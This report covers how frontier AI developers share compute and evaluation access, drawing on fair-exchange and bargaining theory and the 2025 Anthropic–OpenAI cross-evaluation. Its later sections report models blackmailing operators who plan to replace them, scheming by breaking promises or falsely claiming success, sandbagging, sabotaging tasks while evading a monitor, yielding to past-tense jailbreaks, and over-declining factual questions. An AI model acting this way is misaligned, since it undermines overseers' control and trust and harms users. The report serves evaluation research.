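# Sharing AI compute and evaluation access: direct deals, peer coordination and trusted intermediaries

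## What developers share, and what each side risks

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose models. They compete for customers and chips, but each sometimes needs help from a competitor or an outsider. A developer that wants others to believe its safety claims needs someone else to test its model. This requires evaluation access, which is permission to test a model or inspect evidence about it. A developer may also run short of computing capacity, or compute, which is time on the specialised chips that train and run models. It may then have to put its model in another company's data centre.

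Several kinds of organisation deal with developers over compute and evaluation access. Compute providers own data centres and rent out the chips. Evaluators test models they did not build. METR measures how far AI systems can carry out substantial tasks, Apollo Research looks for models that covertly pursue goals their developers never intended, and Irregular focuses on cybersecurity. The developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, says outside tests can confirm a developer's own findings, add an independent method and supplement the developer's expertise. Governments also test models. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a Google-funded study from the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank. The International Network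 for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) links such institutes and lists ten members, including Kenya, Japan, the European Union and the United States.

### Levels of evaluation access

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers who sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't define the word. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three bands of access. With black-box access, a tester sends prompts and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, or the chance to retrain the model on the tester's own data. White-box access lets the tester see all of the model's internals. Developers can grant the following kinds of access, within and beyond those bands, ordered roughly from shallow to deep.

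The public API is the programming interface that any paying customer can use. Testers who use it get the same model as everyone else. This suits a check on the finished product but is a poor way to measure danger, because guardrails hide what the model could do without them, rate limits may leave too few samples for a firm statistic, and the model has already been released. The developer also takes a risk, because others can use the outputs for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The Frontier Model Forum, in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), warns that unauthorised distillation can copy a model's abilities without its safety measures. Anthropic, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent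 accounts to draw over 16 million exchanges from its model Claude. The count is Anthropic's own, but if it is roughly right, competitors can extract a good deal through public access. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, questions the habit of treating distillation as theft.

A developer can also offer an API with the safeguards removed. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests and add classifiers that screen inputs and outputs. A "helpful-only" version of a model lacks the refusals, and the developer can switch the classifiers off. The tester can then look for the upper limit of a dangerous ability and, by running the same test with the safeguards on, measure how much difference they make. OpenAI writes in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that its cybersecurity and biosafety testers worked with both versions. However, a dishonest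 tester could use a model without safeguards to help with a cyberattack, and a careless one could leak notes on how to get round the classifiers.

Visible reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text that many models write before they answer. Developers typically obscure the full version from customers. Access to it helps a tester tell a refusal from a real inability, and can expose sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. It is also very useful for distillation, which the Frontier Model Forum describes as collecting a model's prompts, answers and reasoning and using them to train a second model, which then learns how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. Charnock and colleagues count raw reasoning as black-box access, while Hurel and colleagues count it as grey-box, so a contract that promises "black-box access" may or may not include it.

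Checkpoints are copies of a model saved during training. They let a tester compare earlier versions with later ones and work before release, when a bad result can still change the decision to release. The tester also learns what the developer is about to sell and how good it is. The EU code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests, but Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change so much in that time that the tested version no longer matches the one on sale. In practice, testers have often had far less time, and outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week at most.

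A developer can withhold the weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, and release only the model's scores for each possible next token (a word or part of one). The scores let a tester estimate average performance directly instead of sampling many answers. They can also reveal the model's internal width, *h*. Each list of raw scores is a fixed linear transformation of an internal vector with *h* entries, so a matrix built from more than *h* such lists generally has rank *h*. Full access to the weights also lets the tester watch internal activations, search for hidden backdoors and retrain the model to bring out abilities that prompts alone would miss. Researchers have shown the value of such access on open models, but Charnock and colleagues reported that no outside evaluator had piloted it on a closed one as of January 2026. The risk of a leak helps explain why. In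 February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the weights then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting testers work through an interface or on site.

The deepest level of access covers internal records (training data, the developer's own test results and filter thresholds) and the staff who can explain them. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company, may see much of this. Records let a tester check a safety claim against the evidence behind it. In a limited version of this sharing, OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. This was better than no information, but METR had to take it on trust. Sharing records also exposes how a model was built. Someone who knows the data and methods can build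 a similar model without stealing any files, and an evaluator who serves several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

### The two-sided disclosure problem

Testers also have secrets to protect. Many rely on a private test set, a collection of prompts and answers that they keep out of circulation so that no model can train on it. Running the test requires the model and the test set to be on the same machine, so either the tester sends the test set to the developer's machine or the developer sends the model to the tester's.

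Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) define the problem formally in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. Let m be the model's owner and e the evaluator. Each has a private set of information it wants to keep from the other (Pₘ and Pₑ) and a required set it needs from the other (Rₘ and Rₑ). A privacy problem exists when one side needs something the other wants to keep private, for instance when Pₘ ∩ Rₑ is not empty. The problem is mutual when Pₑ ∩ Rₘ is not empty either. Information here includes procedures, access to models and datasets, and assurances that something is true.

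A developer's weights, architecture, training methods and sampling procedures are commercial secrets, and details of its safeguards would help attackers. Training data may contain personal information or invite copyright claims. A developer may even prefer to stay vague about which version is being tested, since it could then submit a cautious version and sell a more useful one. Evaluators need much of this information to interpret their results. For example, GPT-4 once drew a unicorn in TikZ, a drawing language for documents, which would be less remarkable if its training data contained many such drawings. As an easy improvement, Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identification number, so that evaluators could check whether the tested and released models match without learning how the model works. Until someone can verify the number cryptographically, though,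 evaluators would have to trust the developer to report it accurately.

The evaluator's private information includes its methods, its metrics and its test questions, which may themselves be dangerous if they concern, say, cyberattacks. Volkswagen programmed its cars to detect the US emissions test from steering position, speed and other inputs, and to change their behaviour during it. An AI developer could cheat more easily, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

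In return, the developer wants assurance that testers will stay within agreed bounds and protect what they learn. It doesn't need to read the test questions, but the obvious way to supervise testers is to monitor what they send, which would reveal those questions. Most outside testing runs through the developer's own API, where the developer could log everything. OpenAI offers testers zero data retention, a promise to keep no copies, "where needed", but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an outsider could verify such a promise. The makers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, acted on the same doubt when they tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set and kept their fully private one away from commercial APIs. Secure enclaves, which are hardware-isolated environments whose memory the machine's operator cannot read, might protect both the developer's secrets and the testers'. *Enabling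 External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a small trial.

Letting developers see the test may help evaluators find more. After METR, then called ARC, audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic's staff wrote that they could have helped the auditors find more if they had known the approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer could provide most of that help without seeing the test, by giving deeper access and fuller information, though the evaluator would have to rediscover some things. That seems right, but it depends on the developer's consent, and Bucknall and colleagues also note that under voluntary agreements a developer who dislikes an evaluator's terms can walk away.

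### What a compute host can see, alter and withdraw

A developer that rents compute runs its model on somebody else's machines. Even without inspecting the model, the host can see from billing and network records how many chips the developer uses and when a large run starts and stops. A host that also trains models could guess from these records that a rival's next release is close. The host may be able to read the weights and prompts too, because chips ordinarily hold them in readable form while computing, even if the files on disk are encrypted. It can also change how the model is served, because whoever administers the serving software can change the settings or send requests to a different model. A test would then score the wrong system. Finally, the host can withdraw the capacity when the contract ends, or sooner if it is willing to break the contract.

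Drawing on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, Hurel and colleagues rated the risks of giving outside evaluators access to this kind of infrastructure. They rated model theft through side channels (indirect signals such as timing or power use) and tampering with the serving software as medium risks. They rated the risk of access outlasting its permission as high, because infrastructure access is the hardest kind to detect and revoke. A host has at least as much access as any visiting evaluator, so the ratings plausibly apply to hosts too, though this is an inference, and Hurel and colleagues describe their ratings as only indicative. A developer that rents compute cannot revoke its host's access without moving its systems elsewhere.

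### Direct deals, peer coordination and intermediaries

Parties can arrange these exchanges in three ways. In a direct deal, two parties agree between themselves, and no third party holds assets or runs the test. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in 2025, when each tested the other's models. In peer coordination, several competitors act under common rules, usually through a body that they fund and govern. The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying* cites a Bloomberg report that the three companies share information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect adversarial distillation. An intermediary is a third party that holds assets, runs tests, passes on information or resells capacity for two or more other parties. An evaluator with one client therefore has a direct deal, and becomes an intermediary when a second developer signs up.

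Direct deals between every pair of *n* developers take *n*(*n* − 1)/2 agreements, while a hub takes *n*, one with each developer. Six developers therefore need 15 agreements without a hub and 6 with one. With three developers, the counts are equal. A seventh developer joining the six must negotiate six direct deals or one contract with the hub. These counts assume that every pair wants to deal and that one agreement covers sharing in both directions. They also leave out exposure, since the hub may hold material from all the developers it serves.

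### Five trust questions

Suppose developers A and B have each finished a model, and evaluator E owns 200 secret test questions about breaking into computer systems. E runs them on each model through that developer's API and plans to publish both scores. Five questions about this arrangement show what each party must trust the others to do.

1. Who can see the model? E reads the answers, and the reasoning if A and B allow it. A learns nothing about B's model unless E leaks.
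2. Who can see the test? A and B both can, since the questions arrive on their servers. If A keeps them and trains on them, its next score will rise whether or not the model has become more capable.
3. Who can falsify the result? A can serve a more cautious version than the one it means to sell. E can misreport a score. If A rents its servers, the host can tamper with the software.
4. Who can cut off access? A and B can each close E's account, and a host can switch off the machines under either of them.
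5. Who decides what is published? The contracts settle this. Excerpts that OpenAI has released require testers to obtain its written approval before they publish, and treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. If A has such terms and B does not, the public may see only B's score.

What each developer reveals, and to whom, depends on the arrangement. If A and B drop E and test each other's models, B reads every answer that A's model gives, even though B is a direct competitor, and A can read every question that B chose to ask.

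## What a third party can and cannot fix in an exchange between rivals

If developers A and B exchange test results or access without an intermediary, either may take what the other provides and give nothing back. Computer scientists and economists have worked out when two parties can deal safely on their own and what a third party adds. They wrote about contracts, trade and war, so the applications to AI developers below are inferences.

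### Fair exchange

Suppose A and B have each run a private test for dangerous hacking abilities and agree to swap their unpublished results. Whoever sends first risks that the other will read the results and send nothing back. Computer scientists call this the fair exchange problem. In *Fair Exchange*, Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner set three requirements for a fair protocol (the rules for who sends what and when). First, if both parties are honest and neither gives up, each ends with the other's item. Second, an honest party always reaches a definite end, either success or abort. Third, if someone cheats or sends the wrong item, no honest party gains or loses anything valuable.

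Shimon Even and Yacov Yacobi proved in 1980 that splitting the results into many small messages doesn't solve the problem. Pagnia and colleagues recount the proof. Suppose a fair protocol exists, and A can first read B's results after round *n*. B distrusts A, so B will take part in round *n* only if it can already read A's results. But then B could stop just before round *n*, able to read A's results while its own are still hidden, so the protocol is not fair.

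*A Randomized Protocol for Signing Contracts* (Even, Goldreich and Lempel, 1985) explains that the proof covers exchanges with one decisive message, before which the receiver cannot compute even a single bit of the item. The paper's own protocol partly avoids this condition by having both parties reveal their secrets one bit at a time. A party that quits is then at most one bit ahead, so its partner needs about twice as much computing work as the quitter to find the rest. This only works if the two have similar computing power and each can recognise the right secret. A developer could not recover a rival's missing test score by trying every possibility, because it would not know which score was true. Developers could still swap results one test at a time to limit what a cheat gains, but this offers weak protection if one result matters more than all the others.

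Adding rounds reduces the unfairness but never removes it. Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, considered two computers that exchange messages for *r* rounds to agree on a random bit. If one quits, the other must still output something, so each always has a default output. The two defaults are independent before any messages and match with probability at least 1/2 + ε by the end, so they must become linked somewhere in between. A cheating computer can exploit that step by checking its own default and quitting if the bit is unfavorable. Cleve averaged over 4*r* + 1 simple quitting strategies and showed that at least one biases the honest computer's bit by ε/(4*r* + 1) or more. If honest computers always agree (ε = 1/2), ten rounds leave a possible bias of at least 1/82, and a hundred rounds at least 1/802. The result carries over to exchange because two parties who could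 swap random bits fairly could output 0 if the bits matched and 1 if they differed, which would give them an unbiased coin.

Henning Pagnia and Felix Gärtner gave a different argument in 1999, showing that two computers with a fair exchange protocol could agree on a common value even if one of them might crash. Earlier theorists had proved that no protocol can guarantee such agreement when messages may take arbitrarily long, because nobody can tell a crashed computer from a slow one, so two parties cannot guarantee a fair exchange on their own under those conditions either. Deadlines would remove that ambiguity, but Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that even with reliable timing, fair exchange needs a process that every party trusts in advance. Many researchers also concluded that fair exchange is generally harder than agreement. Orzan and Torabi Dashti (2008), in *Fair exchange is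 incomparable to consensus*, showed that this is wrong for systems where computers crash, because some tools for detecting failures solve only fair exchange and others solve only agreement. A preprint, *Two Party Fair Exchange*, claims to achieve a notion of strong fairness with no third party. If the claim is right, it must relax one of the assumptions behind these proofs.

With a trusted third party, T, fair exchange is easy. A and B both send their results to T, who checks them and forwards both or neither. But T then has to handle every exchange and can read everything. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner, in *Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures*, designed an "optimistic" protocol that calls on T only if something goes wrong. They built it for digital signatures, but it also works for the keys to encrypted data, so A and B could encrypt their test results, send each other the encrypted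 files and then swap keys:

1. A and B send each other enough information to recognise the right key later.
2. A locks its key so that only T can open it and sends it to B, with a proof that T could recover the right key. B can check the proof without learning the key.
3. B does the same for A.
4. A sends its key openly.
5. B sends its key openly.

If both parties are honest, T never learns of the exchange. If A fails to send its key in step 4, B gives T its own key and A's locked key. T opens A's key for B and keeps B's key for A. If B fails to send its key in step 5, T opens B's locked key for A. If A never receives a valid locked key in step 3, it can ask T to abort. T records each decision and refuses any later request that conflicts with it, so A cannot abort once B has obtained A's key. If A tries, T gives it B's key instead. Neither party has to wait for a deadline before going to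 T.

Asokan and colleagues assume that the third party, T, is honest and will eventually respond. T learns nothing useful about the keys if they are given some extra masking and A and B are honest. The scheme in *A fair protocol for signing contracts* relies on a judge who keeps no records of past rulings.

Optimistic protocols still give one side an advantage. In *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage*, Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues proved that in any fair and timely protocol of this kind, a party that waits before calling T lets its opponent control the outcome for a while. Their example is a stockbroker who obtains a buyer's commitment and then looks for cheaper shares. If she finds none, she tells T that the buyer never responded and aborts. In the key swap above, A could likewise wait after step 3 to see how its own product launch goes, then decide whether it still wants the swap.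 According to Chadha and colleagues, a protocol can at most stop A from proving to outsiders that it has this power.

For AI developers, a bigger problem is that the correct key can decrypt a false report. T can check a digital signature with a short calculation, but Pagnia and colleagues note that a description such as "high performance" is too vague for anyone to verify formally. T could ask each developer to register a digital fingerprint of its results on the day of the test. This would expose later edits, but not a careless test or one run on a different model. To catch those, T would have to repeat the tests, which would make it an evaluator. Checking also creates risks. A party that knows how the other will check an item can make a worthless one that passes, just as a developer could train on test questions it has seen. And if A writes the program that T uses to check B's item, A could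 hide an instruction in it to send A a copy of the item.

Access to a model, unlike a report, can be revoked. Pagnia and colleagues advise the owner of a revocable item to send it first, since the trusted third party can undo the delivery if nothing comes back. However, only the third party should have the power to revoke, or an owner could complete the exchange and then take the item back. Developers control their own APIs, so they keep this power unless they give it to the third party. Nobody can revoke what a tester has already learned. A cheated developer could sue, but Pagnia and colleagues rank compensation won in an outside dispute sixth of seven levels of fairness, just above no fairness.

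### Repeated dealing

Rivals can also deal without a third party if each expects to need the other again. Game theorists model a single swap as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each developer gets R = 3 if both share and P = 1 if neither does. If only one shares, it gets 0 and the other gets T = 5. In a single swap, each developer does better by cheating, whatever the other does.

Now suppose A and B swap results every quarter, and each will stop sharing for good if the other cheats once. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one unit of payoff next quarter. Sharing forever is worth R/(1 − δ). Cheating brings T now and P in every later quarter, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Setting sharing at least equal to cheating and multiplying through by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, or

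δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Reciprocity is possible above this threshold but not certain. If each developer expects the other to cheat, both will cheat at any value of δ.

The discount factor, δ, depends on patience and on the chance that the relationship continues. If A values next quarter's payoffs at 95% of this quarter's and thinks another swap is 90% likely, δ is 0.855. Sharing is then worth 20.7 and cheating 10.9. If A instead thinks another swap is only 50% likely, δ falls to 0.475, and cheating is worth slightly more than sharing (5.9 against 5.7). If both know which swap will be the last, reciprocity fails from the start. Neither will share in the last quarter, so neither has anything to lose by cheating in the quarter before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier quarter.

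AI developers have several reasons to expect an exchange to end early. A developer might run out of money, merge with another company or pull so far ahead that its partner's results are no longer useful. The temptation to cheat can also grow. If T rises to 9 while the other payoffs stay the same, the threshold rises to 0.75.

A also gains more from cheating if B takes longer to discover it. If B needs *k* quarters to notice that A's results are false, A collects T for *k* quarters instead of one, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). With the original payoffs, δ must be at least 0.71 if discovery takes two quarters and 0.84 if it takes four. An evaluator who spots false results quickly can therefore make reciprocity possible between developers who could not sustain it alone.

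A third party can also tell others about the cheating. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models the private judges of medieval trade fairs. Traders in the model rarely meet the same partner twice, but a judge keeps a record of cheats who have not paid damages, and other traders refuse to deal with them. If AI developers shared a similar record, a developer that cheated one of them would likewise risk its dealings with all of them. The record would do little to deter a developer that did not expect to need the others again.

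### Bargaining over private values

Two developers that keep every promise may still fail to agree on a price. Suppose one wants to rent computing capacity from the other. The buyer knows how much the capacity is worth to it, *v*, and the seller knows how much giving it up would cost, *c*. Neither knows the other's figure, so the buyer is tempted to understate its value and the seller to overstate its cost.

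In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite (1983) proved that no trading rules can avoid some loss from this. If *v* and *c* are independent and their possible ranges overlap, no rules can at once guarantee a trade whenever *v* exceeds *c*, leave both parties willing to take part, and do without outside money. This holds for any rules the parties or a broker might invent, as long as both parties act in their own interest.

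The proof calculates how much the buyer and seller must each gain to be willing to report honestly. Let the buyer's value *v* and the seller's cost *c* each be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and suppose they trade whenever *v* > *c*. A buyer with value *v* then trades with probability *v*. A buyer with a slightly higher value could pretend to have value *v*, and would get that buyer's payoff plus the small difference in value each time it traded. To keep buyers honest, the expected payoff must therefore rise with *v* at the rate *v*, so a buyer with value *v* must receive at least *v*²/2. This averages 1/6 over all buyers. By the same reasoning, the seller must also receive 1/6 on average. Together they need 1/3, but the average gain from trade is only 1/6, so somebody would have to add another 1/6.

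In a split-the-difference double auction, the buyer submits a sealed bid and the seller a sealed asking price. If the bid is at least the asking price, they trade halfway between the two. Suppose the item is worth *v* to the buyer and *c* to the seller, with each value drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found in 1983 that a buyer who bids 2*v*/3 + 1/12 and a seller who asks 2*c*/3 + 1/4 are each doing the best they can against the other. With these strategies, they trade only if *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4.

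For example, suppose the scale runs from zero to $100 million. If the capacity is worth $60 million to the buyer and costs the seller $40 million, the buyer bids $48.3 million and the seller asks $51.7 million. They don't trade, although a deal would have created $20 million of value. If the capacity is instead worth $80 million to the buyer, it bids $61.7 million and they trade at $56.7 million.

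To find the average result, let *d* = *v* − *c*. For positive gaps, *d* has density 1 − *d*, so the expected gains are

∫ *d*(1 − *d*) d*d* from 1/4 to 1 = 9/64.

If every worthwhile trade took place, the integral would start at 0 and equal 1/6. The auction therefore achieves about 84% of the possible gains, even though it misses 44% of the worthwhile trades, because the missed trades are the least valuable.

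Myerson and Satterthwaite also proved that no unsubsidised arrangement can achieve total gains above 9/64 in this case. Neither an honest broker nor secure computation that hides both figures can improve on this, because the loss comes from the incentive to misreport and not from any leak of the reports. A broker that maximises its own profit arranges a trade only if the gap is at least 1/2, which cuts the total gains to 1/12, and it keeps half of those.

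A government could close the gap with a subsidy. The parties could do without one if both know that every possible value exceeds every possible cost, because they can then agree on a fixed price in between. Joint ownership can also remove the need for a subsidy. Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer (1987), in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, showed that co-owners can always pass an asset to whoever values it most if their shares are equal enough. Each may turn out to be a buyer or a seller, so each has less reason to consistently overstate or understate the asset's value. For two owners with the uniform values above, each must hold between about 21% and 79%. A jointly owned pool of chips might therefore be easier to allocate than one developer's spare capacity.

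### Mediators who filter, and mediators who take sides

A mediator can help by withholding some of what it knows. Suppose A has built a new safeguard and wants B to use it. Only A knows whether it works, and B thinks there is a 50% chance that it does. B can adopt the safeguard, run a trial or reject it. If the safeguard is weak, A would most like B to run a trial, because the results would help A fix it. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

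| | B adopts it | B runs a trial | B rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safeguard works | 2, 3 | 0, 2 | −1, 0 |
| The safeguard is weak | 1, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |

If B believed A's claims, it would adopt any safeguard A called effective and reject any A called weak. A would then call a weak safeguard effective, to get a payoff of 1 instead of 0. B knows this, so it ignores A's claims and runs a trial, for a payoff of 2.

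Now suppose A reports to a mediator. If A says the safeguard works, the mediator tells B so 40% of the time. Otherwise, including whenever A says the safeguard is weak, the mediator stays silent. When B hears "it works", it adopts the safeguard. When B hears nothing, the chance that the safeguard works is 37.5%, and a trial is still B's best choice. If the safeguard is weak, A gets 2 by admitting it and only 1.6 on average by lying, so it tells the truth. B's average payoff rises to 2.2. The silence protects A because B cannot tell an admission of weakness from a good report that the mediator withheld. This arrangement works only if both parties trust the mediator to follow its rule. The example adapts one from Myerson's textbook *Game Theory* (1991), where the unreliable channel is a carrier pigeon.

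Maria Goltsman, Johannes Hörner, Gregory Pavlov and Francesco Squintani (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, worked out how much a mediator can achieve. In their model, one party knows a number between 0 and 1, and the other must choose a number as close to it as possible. The informed party wants the choice to be higher than the truth by a fixed amount, *b*. With *b* = 1/4, a single direct message conveys nothing, and the average squared error is 1/12. The best mediator reduces it to 1/16 by filtering the information and adding noise. An arbitrator whose decisions bind both parties can reduce it to 1/24 without noise. They also found that even unlimited direct talks match mediation only when the conflict between the parties is small. Close rivals should therefore gain more from a mediator than near-allies do, although a mediator cannot help when *b* is 1/2 or more.

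When a mediator also has information of its own, its sympathies affect whether the rivals believe it. Andrew Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, studied mediators who advise one side in an international crisis. Say A is deciding whether to press B for better terms, and the mediator knows more than A about whether B would walk out. Pressing B always carries some risk, so a mediator who only wants to avoid a breakdown will always tell A to give way, and A learns nothing from the advice. A mediator who leans towards A also wants A to get good terms, so A has reason to believe it when it tells A to give way.

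The mediator's bias toward A has to be moderate, as a simplified version shows. Suppose the mediator assigns a value of −1 to a breakdown and β to A getting better terms. If the risk of a breakdown is 10%, the mediator prefers A to press when 0.9β > 0.1, or when β is above 0.11. If the risk is 60%, it prefers A to give way when 0.4β < 0.6, or when β is below 1.5. Its advice is honest when β is between these limits. If β is lower, it always advises caution, and if β is higher, it always tells A to press.

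An evaluator that earns a fee from each completed deal has much the same incentive as a mediator who only wants agreement. If it tells A that B will never grant deeper access to its model, A should be sceptical. A would have more reason to believe an adviser that shared its interests, but the public would then have reason to doubt that adviser if it declared A's model safe.

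## Two developers testing each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's models through each other's APIs. The deal was direct, although Anthropic thanked Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, along with three OpenAI staff, for helping to set it up. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reported Anthropic's results on 27 August, and OpenAI (2025) published its own report the same day. The companies had exchanged results before publishing to avoid misunderstandings.

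### How the tests worked

Anthropic tested OpenAI's general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which write a chain of thought before answering. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also ran its tests on its own models for comparison. All six models were already on sale.

The tests looked for propensities, meaning the harmful things a model tends to do when it has the chance. Both companies relaxed some of the filters outside their models that would have blocked test prompts, so the results don't show what an ordinary ChatGPT user would see. The tests also didn't measure the upper limit of what the models could do, because neither company gave the other a helpful-only version.

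Anthropic's largest test used one AI model to examine another:

1. Researchers supplied 250 short instructions, each describing a situation to explore.
2. A helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4 played the user and invented the surroundings, such as company files, while the tested model responded.
3. Claude Opus 4 then scored each conversation for traits such as cooperation with misuse. It didn't see which model it was scoring, unless the model named itself.

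The scores came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns, and researchers also read some of the transcripts. Anthropic added hand-built scenarios and a sabotage test. OpenAI's tests covered conflicting instructions, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals), invented facts, and scheming, which includes lying and deliberate underperformance.

### Misuse, blackmail and scheming

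Bowman and colleagues found no model "egregiously misaligned". Overall, they rated o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse. They gave detailed help to simulated users who wanted to make drugs or bombs or plan terrorist attacks when their standing instructions encouraged it, and a direct request was usually enough. Claude Opus 4 did many of the same things, but the simulated user often had to give a more elaborate pretext. Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3. All six models sometimes endorsed a simulated user's delusions, and Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did so most often.

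The hand-built scenarios gave a model a reason to act against its operator, such as a plan to replace it. o3 resorted to blackmail in 9% of these runs and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* gives much higher rates for Claude Opus 4 (96%) and GPT-4.1 (80%). However, Anthropic had to modify the scenarios for o3 and o4-mini, so these figures don't show that o3 is ten times safer than Opus 4. Bowman and colleagues treat the results as proof that models can behave this way, not as a measure of how misaligned each one is.

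In the sabotage test, SHADE-Arena, a model must complete an ordinary task and a hidden harmful one while a second model monitors it. The Claude models succeeded at the hidden task significantly more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the gap to their own software, which discarded a model's private reasoning between turns and so probably handicapped o3 and o4-mini. o3 was also worse at sabotage than they expected from its general ability, while o4-mini was better.

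OpenAI built its scheming tests with Apollo Research. In one of the 13 scenarios, a model can get a restricted tool only by promising a supervisor not to use it, and then finds that using it would produce a much better outcome. In another, the model must finish an impossible programming task and may falsely claim success. OpenAI ran each scenario 100 times. Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed least, while o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning enabled schemed more. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* puts the average scheming rate below 25% for every model. Some models wrote in their reasoning that they were probably in a test, which makes their good behaviour harder to interpret.

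In both companies' tests, o3 was among the best-behaved models, which is better evidence than OpenAI's results alone. But when Anthropic let a second auditing agent choose its own lines of attack, in 50 runs per model, o3 did no better than the Claude models.

### Jailbreaks and refusals

For its main jailbreak test, OpenAI disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways, for instance by translating it or adding distracting instructions. An automated grader gave the Claude models slightly lower scores than o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI's staff read many of the failures and concluded that grading errors explained most of the gap.

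One prompt came from a landlord who wanted to turn away families and disabled people without saying so. Sonnet 4 refused outright and passed. Opus 4 instead gave advice on screening tenants lawfully, and the grader marked this as a failure.

Putting harmful requests in the past tense was the most effective way to disguise them from the two Claude models. Both refused to list the best tactics for promoting racism but would list tactics that had worked "in the past". OpenAI's o3 was more resistant to this technique, although o4-mini answered a question about how restaurant owners once faked health inspection records.

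The Claude models kept to their instructions well. In a test where users tried to extract a secret password, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored a perfect 1.000. Reasoning didn't always help. When students tried to talk a model acting as a maths tutor into giving away answers, Sonnet 4 without reasoning beat Opus 4 with reasoning by a wide margin.

The companies' models differed most when they were unsure of a fact. OpenAI asked factual questions with web browsing switched off, and the Claude models declined up to 70% of them. On questions about real people, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined almost ten times less often. o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but it also invented more facts. The older GPT-4o did best on this test. On a second set of short factual questions, refusals varied by subject. Both Claude models declined about 33% of the history questions,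 while Sonnet 4 declined 81% of the music questions.

On that second set, the ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3 and the two Claude models. Whether it is better to answer more questions or fewer then depends on the penalty for an error. Suppose two models are each right 40% of the time when they answer. Out of 100 questions, one answers 95 (38 right, 57 wrong) and the other answers 30 (12 right, 18 wrong). If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses half a point, the first scores 9.5 and the second 3. If a wrong answer loses a full point, they score −19 and −6, so the model that answers fewer questions does better. In general, if both models are right in a share *p* of their answers and each error loses *c* points, answering more questions raises the score only when *p*/(1 − *p*) is greater than *c*.

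The similar ratios also cast some doubt on whether the Claude models declined the right questions. If they could answer as many questions correctly as o3 and declined mainly the ones they would have got wrong, their ratio should have been higher. Either they could answer fewer questions correctly than o3, or they declined many that they would have got right.

### Limits of the comparison

Both companies warned against precise comparisons between their models. Anthropic ran much of its testing through text-only software it had built for Claude. As a result, GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of transcripts. Anthropic left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it didn't work with Anthropic's tools.

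The tests probably favoured the rival's models. Companies tend to write tests around the weaknesses they already know, so a rival's model might pass only because its weaknesses are different. OpenAI's staff found many of the prompts for its conflicting-instructions test by attacking OpenAI's own models, then reused them on Claude. OpenAI also developed almost all its scheming scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models. Anthropic designed its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known faults.

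The companies tested only released models, so a bad result could not delay a launch. Bowman and colleagues were somewhat reassured that the models were already released, since months of public use made further major surprises unlikely. But testing released models also meant that the findings were soon out of date. Before either report appeared, OpenAI had launched GPT-5 in early August, and Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4.1 and found significant progress on misuse.

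### What reciprocity changed

The two rivals were testing each other's models at the same time. An unfair report could provoke another, so both had a reason to be careful. Each also had a reason to relax its filters, because it wanted the other to do the same. These incentives are stronger if both companies expect to deal with each other again, as the theory of repeated exchange predicts.

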